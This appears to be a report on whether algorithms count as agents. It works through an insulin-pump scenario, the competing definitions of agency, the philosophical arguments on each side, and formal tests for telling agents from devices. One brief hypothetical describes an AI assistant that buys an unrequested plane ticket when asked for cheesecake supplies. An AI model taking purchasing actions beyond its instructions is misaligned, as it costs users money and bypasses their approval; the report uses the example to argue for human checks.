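# Whether algorithms are agents, and why safety engineers dispute the general-purpose agent

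## What "algorithm", "agent", "general-purpose" and "standalone" mean

In computing, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Since 2023, software companies have applied the word to products built on language models (programs trained on large bodies of text to produce more text). They often market these "AI agents" as general-purpose, meaning fit for many kinds of work. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether an algorithmic system should be called an agent. Many safety engineers, whose job is to show that a machine will not injure anyone, dispute the "general-purpose" label. They assess equipment for a particular use and reject the idea of certifying software as a general-purpose entity.

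A hospital case shows what depends on these words. A syringe pump pushes a drug into a patient at a set rate, and too much insulin can kill. Medical Xpress (2021) described the usual routine for an insulin infusion. Every hour, a nurse looks up the patient's blood glucose in the health record and uses an algorithm to work out the new rate. A second nurse checks the result before someone keys the dose into the pump by hand, because the record and the pump exchange no data. If a hospital linked the two and let a language model do the nurses' part, should the model be allowed to set the dose rate with nobody checking, and would calling it an agent help to decide that?

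### From algorithm to system with tools

An algorithm is a defined procedure for turning inputs into outputs. The nurses' dosing rule is one, and it is the same algorithm whether it is printed on a laminated card or stored in a computer. It has no effect on the patient until someone or something carries it out.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for computing an output from an input. A training algorithm adjusted the numbers until the outputs fit a large body of data. Nobody wrote a language model's dosing behaviour as a rule, so a pharmacist cannot read it in the file as she would read the card. On a disk, the model is as inert as the card. It becomes part of a running system when a computer loads it and other software feeds it inputs and passes on its outputs. In the hospital, that software could be a program that sends glucose readings to the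 model and shows a suggested rate on a screen.

Tools and permissions change what such a system can do. A tool is other software that the system can operate, such as a browser, a database or the control interface of a pump, and a permission is the access right that lets it do so. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes a common construction in which "scaffolding" software writes prompts for the model and converts its output into commands for outside systems. When the model writes a new rate, the scaffolding turns that text into an instruction to the pump. The same model file can therefore be used in a system that only displays a number and in a system that doses a patient.

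*Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of legal writing on AI agents, holds that three of these surroundings strictly bound an agent's behaviour: the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model), the tool permissions, and the code that coordinates the steps. But tool permissions and system prompts limit an agent in very different ways. If the hospital withholds permission to command the pump, and has built the access control properly, nothing the model writes will move the plunger. A system prompt is more text for the model to process, so it makes some outputs more likely than others but doesn't block any.

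### Four senses of "agent"

The widest sense of "agent" comes from AI textbooks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their chapter *Intelligent Agents*, count as an agent anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They describe its behaviour with an agent function, *f* : *P*\* → *A*, which assigns an action from the set *A* to every possible sequence of perceptions in *P*\*. In their example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. An agent program implements this abstract function inside some physical system.

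A thermostat passes this test. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in the textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, call it an agent because it senses the world and turns a heater on or off. The preference for a pleasant room is the designer's, and the thermostat arguably has no knowledge of it. They also count as an agent an advice-giving computer together with the human who supplies its observations and carries out its advice. By that standard, the nurses and their dosing algorithm already make up an agent. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that even a pocket calculator displaying 4 would qualify, though describing it that way would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as a tool for analysis, not as a way to sort everything into agents and non-agents. From here on, this report uses "agent" for anything that passes this test and has a goal, whoever supplied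 the goal, unless it names a stricter sense.

Philosophers usually require more of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception in which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. If you turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the event was intentional under one of its descriptions, turning on the light. A lamp on a timer could alert the same burglar without anybody acting at that moment. The standard theory adds that desires, beliefs and intentions must cause the movement in the right way. The nurse who raises the insulin rate fits this theory well because she wants the patient's glucose lower and believes that more insulin will lower it. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has anything that corresponds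 to wanting and believing, and some accept simpler kinds of agency that require no such mental states.

In law, an agent acts for somebody else. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law. Under that definition, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. An estate agent who sells a house for its owner is an example.

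This definition fits software badly because it requires two persons who both consent. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what a commercial AI agent does, which makes it hard to identify the single principal that the legal model assumes. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, regard AI agents as "fundamentally software" and advise against applying agency law to them directly. They would instead use the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and leave engineers to build systems that satisfy it.

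The current commercial sense of "agent" is the newest and least settled. An AI agent, in this sense, is roughly a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. Kolt's example is Operator, released by OpenAI in January 2025, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. He contrasts language models as "copilots", which produce content on request, with agents as "autopilots", which take actions themselves.

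Companies define "agent" differently. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares two of their definitions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word only for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building such products, requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow, meaning which step runs next. A program in which the model picks one of two branches and ordinary code does the rest would count as an agent under LangChain's definition, but probably not under Anthropic's.

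*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2023) treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and environment are, the better it adapts to the unexpected, and the less supervision it needs. Bent also accepts degrees, but requires an agent at minimum to have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the state of things between interactions. The planning requirement alone would exclude the thermostat, which Poole and Mackworth count as an agent. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) takes the more deflationary view that "agentic AI" is a way of delivering software to businesses, and that dividing a job among several "agents" is often much like dividing a program into subroutines. Benthall and Clark work at Monitaur,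 which sells AI governance tools, so they have a commercial interest in the testing they recommend, but that interest does not undermine the comparison with subroutines.

Governments have not settled what "agent" means either. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Singapore's framework defines agentic AI as systems that plan across several steps "using AI agents", which leaves "agent" unexplained.

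The four senses give different verdicts on the same four cases:

| Sense of "agent" | Room thermostat | Nurse who sets the rate | Chatbot without tools | Language model that sets the pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI textbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philosophy (standard theory) | No, on most readings | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Law (Restatement) | No | Yes, for the hospital | No | No |
| Commerce | No | No | Usually no | Only if it chooses its own steps |

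The bottom right cell matters most for the hospital. A language model that fills in one number an hour inside a routine controlled by ordinary code is not an agent in Anthropic's sense. It becomes one if it can choose when to read the glucose and when to change the rate, but the patient can receive a fatal dose in either case.

Readers go wrong when they take "agent" in one sense and draw a conclusion that depends on another. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, therefore distinguishes "agentic" as a technical term from the philosophical notion of a moral or knowing agent. Desai and Riedl cite, but resist, a call to take the word "in its legal and social sense" when it refers to software. A hospital manager might take it that way without noticing, by reading "agent" in a sales brochure and expecting something that looks after the hospital's interests.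 *Mind The Gap* describes the equivalent mistake among regulators. If they define an AI agent as something that reasons and decides, they will write rules for its "judgement calls" and neglect the access rights that determine what it can use. Personification means describing software as if it were a person with human abilities or responsibilities. None of the four definitions requires it, although the legal one makes it tempting.

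### "General-purpose" and "standalone"

A general-purpose system is one that its maker offers for many tasks, though EU law has its own definition. Such a system need not be much of an agent. A chatbot without tools can answer questions on both programming and law but changes nothing outside the conversation, whereas a thermostat is an agent with only one job.

Shavit and colleagues also distinguish agenticness from the generality of a system's capabilities, but their measure of agenticness partly counts generality. They include the range of goals a system can achieve in the complexity of its goals, and they rank a program that plays every board game above one that plays only chess on the complexity of its surroundings. A product can therefore score as "more agentic" merely because it is more general, so anyone who uses such a scale should check which of the two has increased.

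"Standalone" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In commerce it often means that a company sells the software as its own product rather than as part of something else. A dose calculator that a hospital buys separately is standalone in this sense, but the control software inside a pump is not. In arguments about safety, the word can mean that a system acts with nothing able to stop it. Software can be standalone in one sense and not the other. A nurse may check every figure from the calculator, while the pump's software may change the rate all night with no one in the room and no other device to catch an error. From here on, this report uses the safety sense, so "standalone use" means that a system's output takes effect with no person and no independent safeguard able to stop it.

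Shavit and colleagues give an example of the difference. A user asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. If the company running the assistant had required the user to explicitly approve each action, the model would have made the same mistake, but the user could have refused the ticket.

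"Able to stop it" has to mean able to stop it in time. A nurse who sees the new rate on a screen an hour after the pump has adopted it is present but is not a safeguard. A device can take her place if it is independent, meaning that it does not fail for the same reasons as the system it guards. Many hospital pumps carry a drug error reduction system, software that compares the programmed dose with limits for that drug. In the APSF Newsletter (2026), the journal of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, one health system reported compliance of over 90% with the system on its new syringe pumps, which does not guarantee that the limits check every infusion. Such limits would catch a tenfold overdose but miss a dose that is ordinary for other patients and wrong for this one. If the language model had permission to edit the limits, they would no longer be independent of it.

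### Hazard, risk, intended use and safety case

Safety engineers describe the pump in their own terms, none of which depend on the word "agent". A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a pump running at the wrong dose rate. It is a property of the pump, drug and patient together, since the same wrong rate would endanger nobody if the pump were connected to a training dummy.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. If the rate is changed every hour, one error per thousand settings means about one wrong rate every six weeks for each occupied bed. Whether that is tolerable depends on how far wrong the rate is, what the drug does, and how soon someone notices.

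A system's intended use is the task, users and conditions for which its maker offers it. "Adjusting insulin for adults in intensive care, under trained nurses, with hourly glucose readings" is specific enough to test. "Helping with clinical work" is too vague to test because it leaves open which patients, drugs and errors the tests should cover. Engineers also use the term "operational design domain" for the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly.

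A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the pump, it would list the hazards, explain what prevents or limits each one, and give the test results that support the explanation. If the hospital moves the pump from adults to newborns, the old argument no longer covers it, even though the software is the same.

### Three separate questions

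The dispute over "general-purpose agents" contains three questions, and an answer to one leaves the others open:

1. Is the system an agent, and in which sense?
2. Is it general-purpose?
3. May it work alone where failure is costly?

A simple controller that adjusts insulin by a fixed formula is an agent in the textbook sense but is not general-purpose. Its maker might still build a good safety case for leaving it unattended within narrow limits. A general-purpose chatbot is not working alone if a nurse checks its every suggestion, whether or not philosophers conclude that it has beliefs. The language model at the syringe pump is also an agent in the textbook sense, and may be one in the commercial sense. The hospital can't learn from either label how often the model would set a wrong rate, or what would stop that rate from reaching the patient.

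## Philosophical arguments for and against calling an algorithm an agent

The simplest objection to calling an algorithm an agent is that a procedure does nothing until someone or something carries it out. Saying that "the algorithm decided to raise the rate" is therefore a category mistake, like saying that the recipe baked the cake. Only a running system that can sense and affect its surroundings could be an agent.

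Defenders of artificial agency can accept that an algorithm alone is not an agent. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) define agents as systems situated in an environment, and whether a system counts as an agent depends on that environment. On their account, a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark, even though its program is unchanged. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that if an AI system had free will, the free will would belong to the whole system that the computer implements when it runs the software, not to the computer as a physical device. He likewise thinks that a person has free will but her brain, as an organ, does not.

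The category objection shows that the dispute is about running systems rather than the model itself. The same model can show its output on a display or control the pump, so whether "the model" is an agent has no single answer. But the objection leaves open whether either running system is an agent, because the same reasoning applies to people. A complete written description of how a nurse chooses a rate wouldn't do anything either, and nobody concludes from this that the nurse isn't an agent.

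Philosophers who deny that "algorithms" are agents usually have an argument other than the category objection in mind. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, uses "algorithms", "robots" and "AI" more or less interchangeably, so her claim that algorithms are not moral agents concerns running machines and does not rely on that objection.

### The case for agency

The following argument combines the views of several authors, none of whom defends all of it:

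1. A system is an agent if it senses its environment and acts on it over time, pursuing an agenda and affecting what it will sense later.
2. Whether a system has the properties of an agent depends on the level of detail at which someone describes it.
3. If people can predict a system's behaviour well by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, that is at least evidence that it is an agent with beliefs and goals.
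4. The evidence is strong if no description without beliefs and goals explains the behaviour as well.
5. Some running AI systems meet these conditions.
6. Therefore some running AI systems are agents.

Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, which Russell and Norvig's textbook definition does not do. If receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Franklin and Graesser therefore require that an agent keep running over time and that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program meets neither condition, because it runs once and then waits to be called again, and its output doesn't normally affect its later input. An ordinary spell checker doesn't meet them either, but one that corrects text as a person types might.

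By this test, the language model that controls the insulin pump is an agent, since each rate it sets affects the glucose reading it receives an hour later. The version that only displays a number fails the test, because a nurse has to act on that number.

Franklin and Graesser's scale runs from the thermostat, with one or two senses and a single action, to human beings, with many senses and conflicting drives. The thermostat also counts as an agent under their definition, because its "own agenda" can come from its designer. They accept this result and admit that the class of agents is too large to be useful until further properties, such as planning or learning, narrow it. An opponent of artificial agency can therefore accept the definition and concede very little.

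Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose three other conditions for agency. An agent is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). They hold that a system has these properties only at a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

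Suppose the pump's model keeps a record of earlier readings. An observer who sees only readings going in and rates coming out may notice that the same reading produced one rate on Monday and another on Thursday. To her, the system has changed its rules. An engineer who can also see the record and the model's fixed parameters finds that the rule has not changed. The system is therefore adaptable at the observer's level of abstraction but not at the engineer's.

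This seems to make agency a matter of taste, since anyone can choose a level at which an algorithm counts as an agent. The best reply is that once the level is chosen, whether the algorithm is an agent is a matter of fact, and some levels suit a given purpose better than others. For example, someone investigating a wrong dose needs the engineer's level, however the system looked from the bedside.

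A person who takes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" explains a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, without considering its machinery. A chess player does this when she reasons that her computer opponent wants to save its queen and will therefore move it. She could hardly work out that prediction from the code. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that people can predict "usefully and voluminously" in this way. He answered the complaint that a computer is only a mechanism by saying that a person is made of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them mindless. Researchers have since developed mathematical versions of the intentional stance.

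Dennett's definition makes agency depend on what an interpreter finds useful, which many people find hard to accept. List keeps Dennett's method but treats the success of an agent description as an indicator of agency rather than its definition. A driving licence similarly indicates that its holder can drive, but is not itself the ability to drive. Physicists believe in gravity because their best explanations need it. List argues that if the best explanation of a system's behaviour needs beliefs and goals, people have the same kind of reason to believe that the system really is an agent.

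List argues that free will requires more than agency. The system must also have alternatives to choose from, and its own beliefs and goals must control what it does. A deterministic program seems to have no alternatives, because its exact state fixes its next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of only a system's beliefs and goals leaves out most of its exact state, so the description can be compatible with several next steps.

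He says a mental state controls an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would have performed it again with the same state in similar circumstances. This suggests an experiment on the pump. If some internal state of the model represents a target glucose level, changing that state should change the rate, but rewording the prompt without changing the state should not.

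List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that language models had learned representations of space and time, including individual "space neurons" that encode coordinates. The representations remained consistent when the prompts varied. This is some evidence that language models have states that work like beliefs, but an intentional agent needs both beliefs and goals, and a representation of where cities lie is not a goal. List claims only to have set out the criteria, not to have shown that any current system meets them.

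### When an agent description is legitimate but useless

A light switch shows the weakness of a purely interpretive test. In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) observes that one can coherently treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. This description fits the switch's behaviour, but it gains us nothing because we already have a simpler account of the mechanism.

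Shoham takes the distinction between legitimate and useful ascriptions from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it also helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

Shoham adds three requirements for calling part of a machine a "belief". One must have a precise theory of belief that roughly fits the ordinary word, show that the component obeys the theory, and show that the theory is of real use in analysing or designing the machine. He points out that if the labels were arbitrary, a programmer could swap "belief" and "commitment" without loss, or call the components F112 and F358.

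The word "know" passed this test in research on networks of processors. Engineers reasoned that processor B would hold back a message because processor A did not yet know that the network was working again. Under their exact definition, a processor knows a fact if that fact is true in every state of the whole network that is compatible with the processor's own state. They could in principle have talked only about states, but their statements would have become complicated and hard to follow. An agent description can therefore be useful without being indispensable, and its usefulness here does not require us to conclude that the processors had minds.

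List avoids the light switch problem by requiring that an agent description be clearly better than its rivals. He excludes thermostats and chess computers because people can explain them well without mentioning choice. He would include a system too complex to explain in practice without referring to beliefs and goals. But whether a system passes this test may depend on how much the person explaining it knows. McCarthy thought that mental descriptions are most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely, and Shoham notes that such descriptions tend to disappear as knowledge grows. For example, children of about four to six claim that clouds move because they follow us around. An agent description of a language model might succeed only because nobody yet understands the model well enough to explain it any other way.

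In his account of control, List argues that a full map of the neurons in a committee member's brain would not replace the explanation that she raised her arm because she intended to vote yes. Slightly different neural activity would have carried out the same intention, so the intention is what made the difference. This argument is convincing for people, but applying it to a language model depends on finding internal states that control behaviour in the same way, and the difficulty of reading the model's parameters is not evidence that such states exist.

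How useful it is to call the system an agent also depends on the question. "The system is trying to keep the patient's glucose in range" may explain why the rate went up after a high reading. It gives an investigator little help if the model wrote 40 instead of 4.0, because a system with that goal would not have done so. To explain the error, she has to look at the prompt, the number format and the model's training. The agent description works best when the pump is working properly, but safety engineers mostly want to understand failures.

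### The case against

The best-known version of the older objection is Deborah Johnson's *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She accepts that computers belong to the moral world, because designers build purposes into them and the results of using them depend on the designer's and user's purposes as well as on how the machine works. But she argues that computers can't be moral agents because they have no mental states, and so no intentions of their own to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) begins with a similar observation, that technological artefacts affect both the decisions people make and how they make them.

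One reply is that an agent's purposes can come from outside it and still be its own. List points to corporations, which economists routinely explain as agents that choose between options to make a profit. Founders and staff supply a company's aims, but he still regards suitably organised companies as agents. The comparison is limited, because the people inside a company have mental states and can intend things on its behalf, and a defender of Johnson can ask what does the same inside a pump.

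Véliz argues that algorithms cannot act for moral reasons without sentience, because a being that lacks it cannot value anything. She defines sentience as, at a minimum, the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. Her argument adapts the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without conscious experience. Véliz imagines a moral zombie that gives to charity or betrays its friends as people do, but feels neither joy nor remorse. She regards present algorithms as partial moral zombies, since they match people only in certain tasks.

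Véliz's example is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She argues that the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea what aching arms feel like. It is carrying out an instruction. She also works through eight meanings that philosophers have given to "autonomy" and considers most of them irrelevant. Acting without help, for instance, is not evidence of agency, since a tornado also acts without help. The relevant meanings are self-government and responsiveness to reasons, and she argues that algorithms have neither. She writes that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons.

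That last claim no longer describes how all algorithms behave. A user can now change a language model's answer by giving it an argument in ordinary words, without reprogramming it. Véliz could reply that the argument works only as input and that nothing matters to the model, but her case would then rest entirely on the model's lack of sentience. A critic might point to people born unable to feel physical pain, who can still understand that it is wrong to hurt others. Véliz could answer that such people feel other kinds of distress, but she can't easily show that understanding harm requires feeling rather than some other way of representing what harm does to people. She admits that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, and places the burden of proof on those who think they do feel.

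In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility. He holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to recognise its actions as its own. According to Keshet, language models meet neither requirement.

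Keshet distinguishes intrinsic from derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means that a state is about something. A person who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that wrongly displays 22°C is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because the number is about temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet classes a language model's output as derived, like the thermometer's. The model learned statistical relations among words, and in his view nothing connected those words to the world for the model itself. He holds the same view of models that also process images or sound, because studies have found that text still dominates their output.

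His title refers to the last step in producing text. At each step, the model computes a score *z* for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software draws one token according to these probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how evenly they are spread. Suppose the pump's model is about to write a rate and can only choose "4" or "5", with "4" scoring 2 points higher. The system writes 4 in about 88% of runs at *T* = 1 and about 98% at *T* = 0.5. The same patient with the same readings can therefore get different rates on different runs. Keshet denies that this variation amounts to choice, because a random draw makes the output uncertain without making anyone its author.

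He is right about the random draw, but a defender of agency need not claim that the choice happens there. If the developer makes the system always take the highest-scoring token, the randomness disappears, but it is still an open question whether computing the scores amounts to weighing options. Keshet argues that it does not, even in "reasoning" models that write out intermediate steps and compare several solutions, because these models select by likelihood, consistency or an outside scoring rule. List would reply that a statistical account at one level does not rule out deliberation at a higher one, just as an account of neurons does not rule it out in people.

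Two parts of Keshet's argument are weaker than the rest. He replies to functionalism (the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role) that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make states meaningful to the system. But functionalists of this kind care about what happens between input and output, so he has not answered them. He also claims that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own outputs and the training process rewards the better ones. This may not make the model's words meaningful to it, but it means that success at a task, as well as word statistics, shaped its behaviour.

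### Proposals to redefine or abandon the word

Two papers from 2025 treat the word "agent" as the problem. Bent would keep the word but separate it from philosophical agency. She uses "agenticness" for agent-like features and reserves "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully in a social or moral setting. She would rate any system that meets her minimum requirements on five dimensions: how it interacts with its environment, how complex its goals are, how well it maintains a consistent state over time, how it learns, and how far it works without guidance. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, for example, rates lowest on learning and higher for keeping a map and returning to its charger.

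This would let two engineers disagree about a particular dimension instead of about the word "agent". Bent's ratings are qualitative, though, and she leaves how to measure them to future research. Shoham made a similar complaint in 1993, writing that "agent" had become meaningless without reference to a particular notion of agenthood, and Franklin and Graesser offered their definition three years later to bring some order. The confusion persisted, so there is little reason to expect another definition to end it.

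Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, propose moving AI research away from the concept of an agent. They call a system "agential" only if it is fully autonomous and produces and maintains itself, which at present arguably covers only living things. "Agentic" systems, including those built on language models, only give the impression of agency, and tools that give no such impression are "non-agentic". They argue that a language model works by transforming large arrays of numbers, and that words such as "belief" and "planning" add no mathematical or mechanical detail. Worse, using these words may lead researchers to try to build vague mental states instead of improving the mathematics.

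The warning is useful, and Véliz quotes a similar one from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who compares such terms to Trojan horses that bring in a web of human concepts. But Gardner and Baulin's definition of "agential" excludes today's machines by stipulation, so it can't be evidence against List. A higher-level description also isn't wrong just because it lacks mathematical detail. Engineers needed the word "know" to think clearly about the processor networks, even though it added nothing to the mathematics.

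### Which disputes are about agency and which about responsibility

Several of these authors disagree less than their titles suggest. Franklin and Graesser define agents without mentioning morality. Véliz uses "agent" roughly for anything that can be the source of action, and argues about what a *moral* agent needs in addition. She could accept that the insulin system is an agent in Franklin and Graesser's sense without changing her argument. List and Keshet, by contrast, disagree partly about agency itself. They dispute whether successfully describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals is evidence that it has them, or only shows how people find it convenient to predict the system.

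Even so, List and Keshet hold similar views on responsibility. List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense but largely lack that capacity. An AI system could likewise make real choices without being an appropriate target for blame. Keshet leaves responsibility with the designers, deployers, users and institutions around a language model. Chan and colleagues describe some algorithmic systems as increasingly agentic, but they also deny that this relieves people of responsibility.

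Floridi and Sanders call an artificial agent morally good if all its actions stay within a threshold defined on the observed features, and evil if any action crosses it. The agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility. If the insulin system met their conditions for agency and the threshold were a safe range of glucose, a single overdose would make it an evil agent that nobody could sensibly blame. Véliz would refuse to call it a moral agent, but all three could agree on what happened to the patient and on the need to prevent it.

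*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether an artificial agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The language model at the pump has fixed parameters, so it does not yet raise that question. People chose the model, connected it to the pump and gave it permission to set the rate, and they remain responsible for those decisions whichever account of agency is correct.

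## Formal tests for telling an agent from a device

Dennett held that people may treat a system as an agent when doing so helps them predict it, but he gave no way to measure how much it helps. Computer scientists have since proposed several measures. With one of these, people who disagree about whether the insulin pump is an agent could in principle examine how it behaves instead of comparing intuitions about minds.

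### Comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the idea that an observer can describe any system as either a device or an agent. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description gives something that the system optimises, and the observer has to work out which outputs would optimise it.

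A thermostat has about equally simple descriptions as a device ("if the room is colder than the setting, start heating") and as an agent ("keep the room close to the setting"). A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to predict as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is a short description, while the device description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

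The method has four steps:

1. List the possible device descriptions and give each a prior weight, meaning its probability before anyone observes the system.
2. Do the same for agent descriptions. Each has a goal and an error rate *ε*, so the agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − *ε* and some other action with probability *ε*.
3. For each family, calculate the probability of the outputs that the system actually produced, averaged over the members of the family according to their weights. Call the results *M*(device) and *M*(agent).
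4. Apply Bayes' rule. If the two families are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)).

The averaging penalises vague hypotheses. An observer who allows a thousand possible goals has to divide the prior weight among them, so each goal starts with very little.

An invented example shows how the result depends on these lists. An object on a grid moves east ten times in a row. The only device description on the list moves north, south, east or west at random, so it gives the ten moves a probability of 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The agent descriptions cover 25 goals, and an agent takes the shortest route to its goal with probability 0.9 per step. If exactly one goal makes east the best move every time, an agent with that goal produces the ten moves with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The observer is sceptical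 and gives "agent" a prior of only 1%, which leaves 0.04% for each goal. The odds in favour of the agent are still high:

(0.0004 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.99 × 0.25¹⁰) ≈ 148 to 1

Now the observer adds a second device, "always go east", and gives it 1% of the device prior. This device predicts the ten moves with certainty, so the odds now favour the device:

(0.99 × 0.01 × 1) / (0.0004 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 71 to 1

The verdict changed because the observer considered one more description, even though the object behaved the same way. Saying that something is "probably an agent" therefore means little unless the observer also says which alternative descriptions were considered.

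### The grid-world results

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a small simulated maze containing four coloured balloons. In their experiment, a device reacts only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which allows 24 possible situations and over 100 trillion fixed rules. An agent heads for one of the four balloons. The table gives the odds calculated from the paper's likelihoods.

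| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | 290 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Along the walls | Device | 110 billion to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if agents may switch goals | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
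| The same path, if agents may not switch goals | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

For the path along the walls, the paper also gives a final probability that implies odds nearer 30 million to 1. Those odds conflict with the paper's likelihoods but favour the same description.

The triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a triangle following a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to reach it. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicts the path along the walls far better than any of the four goals does, though someone might describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls.

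The two rows about switching show the same effect in real results as the invented example. The path is the same in both rows, but the verdict reverses when the observer lets agents change their minds. The huge odds are less impressive than they look, because the calculation assumes that one of the two families is right. Neither family predicted the random path well, and the device family did only slightly better.

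Allowing every description that a computer could run, and giving shorter programs more weight, would not solve this problem. The device list would then include an interpreter that takes any goal and works out how an agent would pursue it. An observer could use it to rewrite any agent as a device, adding only a fixed amount to the description's length, so the odds in favour of "agent" could never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observer watched. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, which weakens this effect. They accept that the prior may reflect the observer's own knowledge and computing power, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

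The calculation uses only inputs and outputs. If a language model set the pump to exactly the same rates as a ten-line formula, the calculation would give the same result for both, whatever was happening inside the model.

### Changing what the system's actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so an observer who compares descriptions might class it as an agent. The paper adds that the method fails in very simple cases, such as a system that makes a single choice between two options, because the description of its behaviour is already so short that naming a goal can't shorten it.

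One formal test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock in a pipe would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chooses and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse reaches its chosen side only a quarter of the time. Left is now the better choice,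 and a mouse that has learned about the new ice over many trials will switch. The mouse needs the chance to learn, because if the experimenter secretly changed the ice for a single trial, even a perfectly rational mouse would choose as before.

Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice. It therefore cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn experiments like these into an algorithm that labels each variable in a system as a decision, a goal or neither.

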